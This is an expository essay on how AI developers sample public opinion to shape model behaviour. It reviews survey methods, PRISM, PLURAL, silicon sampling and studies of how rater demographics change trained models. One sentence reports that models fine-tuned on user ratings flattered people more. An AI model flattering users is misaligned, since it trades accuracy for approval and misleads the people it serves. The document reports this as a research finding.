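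The most common hope, at 19%, was to do better work by handing over routine tasks. Personal growth and help with managing daily life each drew about 14%. About 81% said that AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted. Their leading worries were unreliability (27%), jobs and the economy (22%) and loss of human autonomy (22%). A few answers bear on default behaviour, with 12% worried that AI was too restricted and 11% that it was too agreeable. But most of the material concerns people's general hopes and fears about AI, and a developer could not use it to decide how to answer either of the two prompts.

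Despite their number, the interviewees are not a sample of the public. Anthropic describes them as active users who had found enough value in AI to keep using it, and they chose to respond. Only account holders were invited, so sending more invitations would still have excluded everyone without an account. North America has only about 5% of the world's people but supplied about 23,000 of the interviews (29%), while South Asia has about a quarter of the world's people but supplied roughly 5,000 (6%). The day after publication, Anthropic corrected a sentence stating that 67% of "people" viewed AI positively, changing "people" to "interviewees". Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) acknowledges that details such as occupation are also uncertain, because Claude inferred them from passing remarks.

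Such interviews miss people who do not use AI. Anthropic (2026) first reached them through a commissioned online survey of 51,993 Americans. Among these non-users, 70% worried about AI causing job losses, compared with 54% of people who used AI at work every day. Becoming unable to think without AI worried 62% of people who never used it at work and 46% of those who used it there daily. Using AI may reassure people, or worried people may avoid it. In either case, a company that heard only from regular users would underestimate how common both fears are. Views on government involvement in developing and regulating AI differed less, with support from 74% of people who used AI daily both at work and at home and 71% of Americans overall.

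The omission has practical consequences, because Anthropic says that what it learns from its interviews helps to shape how it builds Claude.

Feedback buttons are a narrower channel. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and examined the interface's feedback options. Users could give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, add a written comment, or compare a regenerated answer with the original. About 76% had used the thumbs, and 29% had written a comment. Those who wrote comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development or report on how well the system performed. Social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. The respondents were mostly young men, and the researchers had looked for people who gave feedback, so the percentages do not describe ChatGPT users in general.

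The limits of the design do not depend on the survey. A person had to send a prompt before rating anything, could not discuss the rating with other users through the feature, and could not change it later. The manager could give a thumbs-down to a refusal, and OpenAI might use that rating in training, but a woman whom the manager rejected would have no way to rate the answer. Cooper and Zafiroglu want companies to hold a continuing dialogue with different groups about what language models are for, which a rating of one answer cannot provide.

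### Non-users, children and people offline

Some people don't use a model because they have never heard of it. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), only 51% of 1,690 US adults had heard of Claude. Others have no need of it or refuse to use it on principle, and that refusal is an opinion that feedback buttons don't record. People who have never used a chatbot can still read two answers to the hiring prompt and say which is better, which is roughly what participants did in OpenAI's study. Their inexperience is a stronger reason to discount their views on how a long conversation should go.

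Children are harder to include. A model that helps a teacher mark essays affects a ten-year-old who has never used it, so the all-affected principle counts the child. Arrhenius separates being affected from being able to take part, and mentions that proxies could represent people who cannot. Parents are the obvious proxies, but their interests can differ from their children's, for example over whether a model should keep what a teenager tells it private. Many teenagers can speak for themselves, and even young children can say whether an explanation confused or frightened them. Anthropic's American survey had a minimum age of 16. Only 3% of the people Anthropic interviewed worldwide raised harms to children and other vulnerable groups.

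People without internet access can't answer an online survey, a problem statisticians call coverage error. They can still be recipients. For example, a bank may use a model to assess a farmer's loan application, and the farmer may learn only that it was rejected. Some of the villagers in the polygyny prompt are probably in this position. To include them, a developer would have to send interviewers who speak the local languages and interview wives out of their husbands' hearing.

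## What makes a sample of the public representative

Once a developer has decided which public it wants to hear from, it can still question only a few of the people in it. Studies often call those few "representative", a word with at least three meanings:

- The sample matches the population on a list of traits, such as age, sex and ethnicity.
- Everyone in the population had a known chance of selection.
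- The sample includes every important viewpoint.

A sample can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a developer wants to know what Americans think a model should say to the manager who would rather not hire women. Three hundred volunteers from a survey website could match the census on age, sex and ethnicity, even though people who had never joined the website had no chance of taking part. Three hundred people drawn at random from all American adults would each have had a known chance of being selected, but the sample might still include too many pensioners. A panel of 12 could include a woman who has lost a job to such a manager, an employment lawyer, a small employer and someone who thinks models should answer every question, but the developer couldn't tell from it how many Americans agree with each of them.

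The kind of sample a developer should aim for depends on what the developer wants to learn. Estimating how many people hold a view requires knowing each person's chance of being selected. Finding out which views exist requires searching for them, as with unknown harms, because a random sample of 100 people has about a 37% chance of missing a view that 1% of the public holds. A sample that matches the census is easier to get than either of these, but the match alone guarantees less.

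### Drawing the sample

The target population is the group whose views a study is meant to describe, such as all American adults. The sampling frame is the list or other source from which researchers pick people. People in the target population who are missing from the frame cannot be selected, which is how coverage error arises.

Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* shows how survey companies build a good sampling frame in the United States. They start from the Post Office's nearly complete file of residential addresses, draw addresses at random, and write to the people who live there, inviting them to join an online panel. This produces a probability sample, in which every member of the target population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. For a quota sample, the company instead takes volunteers, who may have clicked on an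 advert or signed up to earn rewards, until the numbers match the population on chosen traits.

Non-response distorts even a random sample when the people who ignore the invitation differ from those who answer it. Pew compared three probability panels with official records, and all three overestimated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 percentage points, even after adjustments for volunteering and voter registration. People who vote are apparently also more willing to take surveys. A consultation about political neutrality would therefore over-represent people who care about politics.

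### Precision, small groups and weights

Even with no missing replies, a random sample differs from the population by luck. The usual measure of this is the 95% margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of people giving an answer and n is the sample size. Suppose half of 1,000 people say that a model should give its own opinion on basic income when a user asks for it. The margin is about 3 points, so the range runs from 47% to 53%. If a developer drew many such samples, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true figure. The size of the population hardly matters, so a sample of 1,000 has about the same margin for the United States as for Norway.

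Estimates for small subgroups are less precise. If 50 of the 1,000 people are Muslim, the margin of error for Muslims alone is about 14 points, so a result of 50% is compatible with anything from 36% to 64%. A developer can reduce this margin by oversampling, which means deliberately selecting more people from a small group than its share of the population. With 400 Muslims and 600 others, the margin for Muslims falls to about 5 points. Each Muslim participant must then count for less in the overall result, so that the group still has 5% of the influence. This makes the estimate for the whole population less precise, equivalent to one from a simple random sample of about 660 people.

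Weighting means counting some people's answers more than others'. Researchers also use it to correct an unbalanced sample. In the following invented example, too many young people answered the question about basic income.

| | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample | 60% | 40% |
| Share of the population | 40% | 60% |
| Want the model to give its opinion | 70% | 40% |
| Weight for each person | 2/3 | 3/2 |

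Without weights, support is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%. With each age group restored to its share of the population, it is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40% = 52%. The correction costs some precision, because the result now leans on 400 older people. A standard formula divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights:

effective sample = 1,000² / (600 × (2/3)² + 400 × (3/2)²) ≈ 857

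The margin of error rises only slightly, from 3.1 to 3.3 points, which is a small price for moving the estimate by six.

Neither formula corrects for volunteers who differ from everyone else in ways that nobody measured. Suppose all 400 older participants use chatbots, while half of the older people in the population do not, and only 20% of those non-users want a model to give opinions. True support is then 30% among older people and 46% overall, but the weighted estimate is still 52%. Recruiting 100,000 volunteers of the same kind would shrink the margin of error to about 0.3 points without correcting the estimate. Asking about chatbot use wouldn't help either, because the sample contains no older non-users to give more weight.

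### How far off volunteers are

In 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, 29,937 American adults in all, and applied the same weights to each. It compared the results with 28 figures from government surveys and records, on subjects such as health, work and voting. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8, although the opt-in companies had filled quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and education. Among adults under 30, the average error was 3.6 points for the probability panels and 11.2 for the opt-in samples.

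Pew traced much of the error to bogus respondents, people who click through a survey for the reward and tend to say yes to everything. In the opt-in samples, 15% of adults under 30 answered yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% or 2% in the probability panels. In December 2023, for example, an opt-in poll by The Economist and YouGov reported that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls that finding almost certainly wrong. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* recounts that when Pew surveyed a probability sample, it found very few young people who denied the Holocaust.

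Opt-in samples can supply many members of small groups that random addresses would reach only at great expense, but Pew found some of their largest errors among Hispanic adults and young adults. Opt-in samples don't always do worse. Two of the three came within a percentage point of the true turnout in 2020, and Pew accepts that recent election polls are an exception. Pew's benchmarks are facts about people's lives. No official record shows how many Americans want a model to refuse the manager's request, so nobody can say how large the error would be on a question like that.

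Participants can now have a language model write their answers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same short survey on two crowdwork sites and flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk as using one. Each group had only about 50 people, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Many of the datasets behind early language models came from Mechanical Turk, and a developer that used it today might get answers written mostly by other models.

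### PRISM

Kirk and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on human feedback and found that almost all of it relied on crowdworkers, and that in at least 13 papers the researchers did some of the work themselves, such as writing prompts or judging answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to do better in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruiting 1,500 people through Prolific in late 2023 and paying them £9 an hour.

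Each participant filled in a survey about their background, their values, their use of language models and how they wanted a model to behave. The researchers then asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to the participant, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued the conversation with the model whose answer they liked best. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer because they wanted people's own views.

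The PRISM project collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, and it linked every rating to the pseudonymous profile of the person who gave it. These profiles matter as much as the size of the sample, because anyone who suspects that PRISM has too many graduates can analyse graduates' ratings separately or give them less weight. Most earlier datasets recorded little or nothing about the raters, so outsiders could not make these adjustments.

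The sample illustrates the three meanings well. For the United Kingdom and the United States, the researchers bought what Prolific sells as representative samples, with 300 places each and quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. These are quota samples of volunteers. A cyberattack interrupted some participants, and their places went to others before they came back to finish, so the samples grew to 341 and 386. The researchers checked both against the census and found that the British sample was fairly close but had too few people over 65, while the American one had too many white and middle-aged people.

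Prolific also matches each trait separately, so a sample can have the right number of women, of Asian people and of people aged 45 to 54, yet include no Asian women aged 45 to 54. The researchers found this gap in their data. They rebalanced the samples by leaving people out, which reduced them to 243 and 230 people and still left some groups about 7 percentage points away from their census share. They note that matching the observed traits more closely meant using a smaller sample, which is likely to be less representative on traits they could not observe.

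The sampling frame strongly limited where PRISM's participants came from. The researchers wanted people who were fluent in English and lived in the country where they were born. All 6,584 workers in Africa who met these criteria were in South Africa, and Asia had only 32 outside Israel. The 75 countries in the dataset's description are where participants were born. Participants lived in 38 countries, with almost half of participants in the United States or the United Kingdom and none in India, China or Nigeria. PRISM covers a much wider range of people than the 40 annotators behind InstructGPT, but its sample is too narrow to show what Africans or Asians want from a model.

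### Letting some people choose for the rest

PRISM's most useful experiment tests how a small group's choice of model affects everyone else. Training a new model on each group's feedback would have been ideal, but PRISM used an approximation that required no training, in which each group chose its favourite of the 21 existing models.

In each round, a computer drew some participants at random, found the model they rated highest on average, and calculated how satisfied a wider population would be if that model were imposed on them, judging by the ratings they had given it. The researchers repeated this with groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 from the whole American sample, and with groups of 100 that contained only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over. They measured satisfaction by the model's average rating and by how often people had chosen it over the others on their screen.

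Small groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less, because a group of ten can easily have unusual tastes. In a related analysis, even random groups of 100 could barely distinguish between the ten best models. Groups of 100 men tended to pick worse models for the American sample as a whole than mixed groups of 100 did, and drawing the choosers from only one group tended to make people outside it less satisfied.

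Average satisfaction is a poor test of fairness. In one study, models chosen by groups of 100 white people satisfied the American sample more on average than models chosen by mixed groups, but they satisfied non-white participants less. White people made up most of the sample, so a model that suited them raised the average. A developer that looked only at the average would have concluded that it could leave non-white people out of the groups choosing the model.

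No choice of raters could please everybody. Even the model most popular with Americans won only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside others, so people usually preferred a different model.

The British sample gave similar results, as did a version that filled in ratings for models a participant had never seen. But the subgroups were small, and participants chose their own topics. If men and women talked about different things, some of the apparent difference in taste could reflect which models were good at which subjects. Kirk and her co-authors say this experiment can't separate the two.

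### What has changed since PRISM

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on the ratings, which the simulation had not done. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on everyone's feedback and made a second version that also adjusted to each individual. In a blind test, 530 returning PRISM participants compared both versions with the original Llama model and with one given a written description of the user.

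After the first message, participants preferred the personalised version in 31.8% of trials, the pooled version in 28.5%, the original in 22.0% and the one with a written description in 17.7%. Training on the ratings of people who disagreed therefore still produced a model that more of them liked, and personalisation added little. This softens the 45% result, because people can have different favourites and still share many wishes. However, part of the trained versions' advantage came from longer answers, and both flattered people more. The experiment also didn't train a model on the ratings of men alone or white people alone, so it doesn't replace the simulation.

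The follow-up also tested how quickly a consultation goes out of date. When participants saw the instructions they had written in 2023 for an ideal model, 92% agreed that these still reflected their wishes. Their habits had changed far more, with daily use of language models rising from 5% to 32% and the share who had never used one falling from 19% to 2%. A developer that kept consulting the same panel would soon hear from almost no non-users. About two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and those who did may have had more settled views or more interest in AI.

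Other researchers have fixed the problem of small subgroups, at least in two countries. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compare 28 models in pairs. They recruited by age, ethnicity and politics, then weighted the results to match the census. Rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came second among British adults under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 and over, a difference that a developer with mostly young raters, as InstructGPT had, would have missed.

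The three researchers work for Prolific, and their participants came from its pool, so although the study has far more people than PRISM, its sampling frame is much the same. The pool is large for a volunteer panel but small relative to a national population. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) counts 101,954 active workers in the United States, fewer than one in 2,000 American adults. In that paper's survey of workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, those with fewer than 100 completed studies were underrepresented in all three countries. People who have taken part in hundreds of studies may read instructions carefully, but few members of the public have had that much practice.

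### Turning national surveys into training data

Social scientists have already drawn probability samples in much of the world, at a cost that no AI research group could easily match. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) try to use that work, starting from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines two long-running projects and contains answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries. Trained interviewers usually questioned at least 1,200 people per country, face to face and in widely spoken local languages, so the survey includes people whom Prolific can't reach.

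Training requires prompts and replies, so the researchers had to convert the multiple-choice survey answers into that form. They first kept only the questions about what people ought to do, such as how much importance to give to family or work, and left out those about personal habits or beliefs about how the world is. They then gave a language model each respondent's answers and background and had it invent everyday dilemmas. For someone who put family far above work, it might write a prompt about a well-paid job a long way from ageing parents. The model also wrote one reply in line with the respondent's values and one that went against them, and a second step expanded both into the style of an assistant. The first release covers 100 people in each of 20 countries, selected to match the national sample on sex, age and education, and contains about 500,000 sets of a prompt and two replies.

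Much of the original information survived the rewriting. A simple program correctly identified which of five countries a respondent lived in 89% of the time from the survey answers and 78% of the time from the invented material, compared with 20% by guessing. The researchers then trained a separate small model for each country. Training narrowed the gap between each model's answers and its country's scores in GLOBE, an independent study of cultural values, by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. In a blind test, people in India, Brazil and Japan chose the trained model's answer as more typical of their country 66% of the time. They chose it 57% of the time over the answer from a model trained on Community Alignment, a set of ratings from five countries, but that result could be due to chance.

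These results are encouraging but less general than the coverage of 92 countries implies. GLOBE's scores come from middle managers. The people in the blind test were mostly young men, and they saw the prompts on which the two models differed most. All the training material is in English. The trained models also differed from each other far less than the countries they were supposed to resemble, keeping only about 18% of the variation between countries. The paper attributes much of this to the training method, because an alternative method kept 30%.

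A deeper problem is that the survey never asked anyone how a model should behave. A respondent who believes that men have a stronger right to scarce jobs than women has given an opinion about employment. PLURAL turns that opinion into an example in which a good assistant takes the same side, as the paper openly acknowledges. The respondent might well prefer an assistant that stayed neutral, or one that kept to the law when a manager asked how to avoid hiring women. PLURAL therefore has an excellent sample, but for a different question from the one developers need to answer. Its respondents also had no opportunity to object to this use of their answers. A developer could use the data to find where its models' assumptions differ from those common in a country, but it would still have to ask people there what they wanted done about the differences.

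### Asking a language model to play the public

Silicon sampling is a cheaper substitute for recruiting people. A researcher gives a language model a profile, such as a woman in her thirties with a degree who votes Democrat, and has it fill in a questionnaire as that person. Repeating this with thousands of profiles produces an artificial sample of the public in an afternoon.

Some early results looked good. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) mentions a study in which models' moral judgements correlated with people's at above 0.9, though the paper's main concern is how many choices such work leaves to the researcher. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) describes the best case for imitating individuals. Researchers gave models transcripts of two-hour interviews with real people, and the models predicted those people's answers to a national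 survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when asked again. This could save a developer from going back to its participants with every new question, but it doesn't help find people who weren't in the sample, because each imitation requires a two-hour interview with the person being imitated.

The imitations are much worse when the model has only a demographic profile. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on an American survey of social attitudes and a survey of values in 63 countries. It compared each model with a simple table that gives the most common answer among real people of the same age, sex, education and so on. No model predicted individuals' answers better than the table on the American survey, and all four were between 11 and 22 percentage points less accurate than the table on the international one.

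The models also stereotyped people by their politics. Political leaning accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but it accounted for as much as 67% among the imitations. A developer that tested an answer about basic income on such imitations could easily conclude that left and right are two solid, opposed blocs, when the real groups overlap. The larger models were at least as bad as the smallest.

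A simulated sample of the public can match the totals for every question and still misrepresent how individuals combine their answers. If half the public wants models to discuss religion and half wants them to discuss politics, the totals are the same whether those are the same people or different people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured how close each real person's set of 100 answers was to that of the most similar simulated person. They scaled the distance so that a second sample of real people would score about 1, with higher scores meaning that some people had no close counterpart. On American answers to a survey of values, the six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A program that drew each answer separately from the real totals scored 1.16, and one that also used the links between pairs of answers scored 1.04.

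The two programs had the advantage of having seen the real data. More capable models and more reasoning lowered some scores to about the level of the cruder program, but no setting beat the better program. This failure concerns the third meaning of "representative". Artificial respondents are worst at representing people with unusual combinations of views, and those are the people a developer most needs help to find.

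Averages can also mislead when a model could not have memorised the data. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models against an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010 on buying instant noodles. The models reproduced the broad effects of changing the conditions, but a baseline that ignored the conditions matched the spread in the number of packets people bought better than any model did.

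PRISM-X provides the most direct test for questions about model behaviour, because it repeated the whole experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. GPT-4o was given the person's background, their description of their values and their instructions for an ideal model. The simulated participants reproduced the overall popularity of the four models almost perfectly. But they picked the real participant's favourite only 32% of the time when they held their own conversations, and 40% of the time when they were shown the participant's real conversations. Guessing would give 25%, and people's own rankings and ratings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

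The imitations also favoured whichever model came first in the list, choosing it in 45% of trials and the last one in 7%. When they could choose the subject, they tended to pick safe debates such as remote work and basic income. Real participants brought up abortion, immigration and the war between Israel and the Palestinians, where a developer's decisions about default behaviour are hardest.

Newer models and fuller profiles may narrow these gaps, and imitations are already useful for finding confusing questions before real people see them. But even an accurate imitation would not give people a say, and it can't reveal a harm that is absent from the model's training data.

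### A checklist for any study of the public

Few studies will meet all of these requirements. Failing one is a reason to limit a study's conclusion, but not always a reason to discard the study.

1. The study names its target population and keeps its conclusions within it. A sample of Americans, like the one behind Anthropic's experiment with publicly written principles, supports conclusions about Americans.
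2. It describes the sampling frame and says who is missing from it. Typical absentees are non-users, children, people offline and people who don't read the language of the study, which in OpenAI's 19-country project was English.
3. It says whether the researchers selected people at random or people volunteered. If they volunteered, it does not present a margin of error as the whole of the uncertainty.
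4. It reports how many people the researchers invited, how many replied and how many finished.
5. It lists the traits on which the sample matches the population, including combinations of traits, and gives the gaps that remain. At least one trait should bear on the subject, such as how often people use chatbots.
6. Its subgroups are large enough for the claims it makes. With two random groups of 100, a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be luck.
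7. It publishes results with and without weights, and the effective sample size.
8. It checks for careless, dishonest and machine-written answers.
9. It reports how satisfied each group is with the outcome, as well as the average.
10. It makes a separate effort to find people with rare views or unusually high stakes, and does not use their number to estimate how common their views are.
11. It links answers to anonymised profiles, so that outsiders can repeat the analysis with different weights.
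12. Real people answered the question that the developer has to decide. If the study used older surveys or simulated respondents instead, it tested them against real people on that same question.

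## Whether it matters who is asked

A good sample of raters is expensive, and the money is wasted if almost any group would have produced the same model. The choice of raters matters only if different groups rate the same answers differently and the models trained on their ratings then behave differently enough for people to care.

Researchers first checked whether finished models resembled some groups more than others. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues built a test called OpinionQA from questions in Pew's surveys of Americans. They found that models' answers over-represented some demographic groups and under-represented others, according to *Speak vs. Know* (2026). Also in 2023, Durmus and colleagues extended the method beyond the United States with GlobalOpinionQA, which combines questions from Pew and the World Values Survey.

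*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) has the newest comparable result. The researchers put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared the answers with those of people in 13 countries. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1, the models' default answers in English were between 0.31 and 0.37 away from people's. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because a model gave one answer to each question while people within a country disagreed. If 60% of a country say yes and 40% say no, a model that says yes is still 0.4 away. GPT-5.4's distance fell from 0.34 to 0.27 when the researchers asked it to predict what a person from the country would say, so the model had information about people's views that its default answers did not reflect.

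In content moderation, models' judgements are also closer to those of some groups than others. On most of the datasets in *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), they were closest to those of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from those of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, but on one dataset the pattern varied by model.

None of these results shows that raters caused the gaps. Pretraining, the choice of prompts or the developer's instructions could also have caused them. To isolate the raters' effect, researchers have to compare models trained on different people's ratings.

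### Different people, same answers

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person read five prompts with a model's answers and rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that each answer was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotyped or helpful, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

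All the raters saw prompts about gender, drawn from the same pool of 1,761 prompts with answers. The researchers wanted raters to see some offensive material, so they generated the answers with a small model that had no safety filtering. They sometimes instructed it to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. One prompt was a question about why Australian women were so aggressive and stupid, and the model's answer treated this as true and attributed it to their upbringing and schooling.

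Men's odds of agreeing that an answer was toxic were 18% lower than women's. Stating the gap in odds makes it sound larger than it is. If half of the women agreed (odds of 1 to 1), about 45% of the men would agree (odds of 0.82 to 1).

Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of rating an answer higher for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. People in their fifties found the answers less helpful than people under 30 did. Living in Germany rather than the United States made no significant difference on any of the five dimensions.

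Of the 70 comparisons of this kind, seven were statistically significant at the usual threshold, compared with the three or four expected by chance. At least three would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons, but the toxicity gap between men and women would not. Groups therefore seem to rate answers differently, but only on some dimensions and by modest amounts.

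Disagreement within each group was much wider. Ali and colleagues measured how closely members of each group agreed when rating toxicity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Women and men each scored 0.38, and the liberal, conservative, Black and White groups scored between 0.33 and 0.44. A rater's sex or politics is therefore a poor guide to how that person will rate a particular answer.

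A developer who treats a group as having a single view will lose these differences. In *Population Fidelity*, Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open models on Mexicans' answers to the World Values Survey. The models' answers to other questions moved closer to the Mexican average, but the models became no better, on average, at reproducing differences between groups of Mexicans.

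### Different people, different models

Ali and colleagues then trained separate versions of seven open models on each group's ratings, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model to be more likely to produce the higher-rated of two answers, without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and classified each answer as emotionally aware or not. Its assessments matched those of two human experts 85% of the time in a check on 50 answers.

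Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. Each gap appeared only on the quality the groups had rated for training. For example, models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness.

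Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White participants had, perhaps because the two groups had different ideas of what emotional awareness looks like. GPT-4o-mini then graded the trained models by its own standard. The model trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower, but this does not show that Black users would like it less, and the experiment did not test whether they would.

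The agreement between the seven models is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because all seven learned from the same ratings. The study had only 138 Black participants, who supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. If their tastes were unusual, every model would have learned them. Training models on two random groups of the same size would show how much results can differ by chance alone, but the study did not do this.

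Whether differences of 3 to 5 points matter depends on how many people use the model. A gap of 4.9 points means about one answer in 20 changes from emotionally unaware to aware, or the reverse. A small average difference can also hide a larger loss for a minority, as happened when PRISM's all-white groups chose models that suited non-white participants less.

The models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and their makers had removed or omitted safety training. A large commercial model that rarely produces a toxic answer has less room to change. The subject of gender may also have exaggerated the gap between men and women. On the other hand, nearly everybody wants less toxicity, so the experiment provides little evidence about questions on which groups want opposite things.

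### What happens to the ratings afterwards

In the same study, the researchers also varied how they collected and processed the ratings, and most of these choices had larger effects than swapping one group of raters for another.

| Change to the training | Extra reduction in toxicity, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 3.5 |
| A five-point scale instead of agree or disagree | 4.4 |
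| Every rating kept instead of a majority vote | 8.4 |
| DPO instead of another training method, GRPO | 13.9 |

Keeping every rating cut toxicity by 24.2 points compared with the untrained models, while taking a majority vote on each answer cut it by 15.8. The paper bases its claim that preserving disagreement worked 53% better on these figures. With an average of three raters per answer and five possible ratings, there must often have been no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. That helps explain why majority voting did little better than picking one rater's view, which cut toxicity by 14.6 points.

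Averaging the ratings cut toxicity by 22.9 points, almost as much as keeping them all. An average also replaces several people's views with one number, so Ali and colleagues' result is not strong evidence that a model needs to be trained on the disagreement itself. It does suggest that developers should keep information about how strongly people feel. Using only answers on which all the raters agreed cut toxicity by just 3.9 points, but this rule also discarded about 85% of the answers, and having less data may account for much of the shortfall.

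The last row of the table comes from models trained to reduce toxicity and improve emotional awareness at the same time. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, has the model write several answers to a prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. GRPO cut toxicity by only 2.0 points, compared with 15.9 for DPO. When DPO was used to reduce toxicity alone, it cut it by 24.3 points.

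The comparison between men and women is extreme, since few developers would replace an all-male panel with an all-female one. A more realistic change, such as raising women's share from 40% to 50%, would presumably have a much smaller effect. But a developer who handles the ratings badly could lose a third of the benefit of collecting them, however good the sample is.

### When all the answers express the same values

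Even good processing cannot recover a preference that people had no chance to express. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on religious faith, and others would want a secular one.

Suppose the public is evenly divided, and a developer has a perfect random sample of 1,000 people.

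1. The model writes four answers for them to compare. By default it writes four secular ones, which differ only in how warm they are.
2. Each person picks a favourite. A devout person cannot pick a religious answer, so he or she picks the warmest.
3. A reward model learns from the gaps between the answers' scores. If an answer's score depends on its warmth and its religious content, with weights w and f, the gap between two answers is:

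   r(A) − r(B) = w × (warmth of A − warmth of B) + f × (faith in A − faith in B)

4. All four answers contain no faith, so the last term is zero whatever f is. Training can work out w, but a strong taste for religious answers and a strong dislike of them fit the data equally well.
5. The trained model becomes warmer and stays secular.

Asking more people gives a better estimate of w but no information about f, which would be just as unknown if all 1,000 raters were religious. An occasional religious answer from the model helps only a little. If one in every 100 answers is religious, only about 40 of the 1,000 raters will see one among the four they are shown.

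Training will still pick up whatever does vary, including things the developer cares little about. For example, when Kirk and colleagues trained models on PRISM's ratings, the models' first replies became 71 characters longer on average.

Zhang and her co-authors, most of them at Meta, tested whether real models offer so little choice. The survey company YouGov recruited 15,000 adults, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and matched each sample to the country's population on age, sex, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help talking to one's mother, and chose among four answers to each. Two answers expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the standard answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 model.

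Most of the prompts used one of two scales that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and respect for authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, meaning economic and physical security, to "self-expression", which includes personal autonomy and tolerance of diversity. In every country, people's choices were spread widely across both scales. The pattern of choices was very similar in all five countries, possibly because the prompts were about everyday matters rather than politics.

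The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. The range of these answers covered only 41% of people's scores, and making the models choose their words more randomly did not reliably widen it. In Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

The 41% probably overstates how many people the models fail, because it excludes every time someone chose the standard Llama answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected if all four answers were equally attractive. People may have preferred its values or just found it better written, and the survey cannot separate the two. Including these choices moved people's scores towards self-expression, but a substantial share in every country still leaned the other way, and opinion on tradition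 remained evenly balanced.

### Making the answers differ

Developers usually have a model write each answer separately, so it gives its default answer several times. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely.

The effect appears even when a user only says they are procrastinating and want to chat. Four answers that GPT-4o wrote separately all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When the model wrote four answers together, one suggested talking through the unfinished task, another recommended spending five minutes on it, and another said that life isn't all about productivity. Across the 60 prompts, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share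 with at least one survival answer from 30% to 53%.

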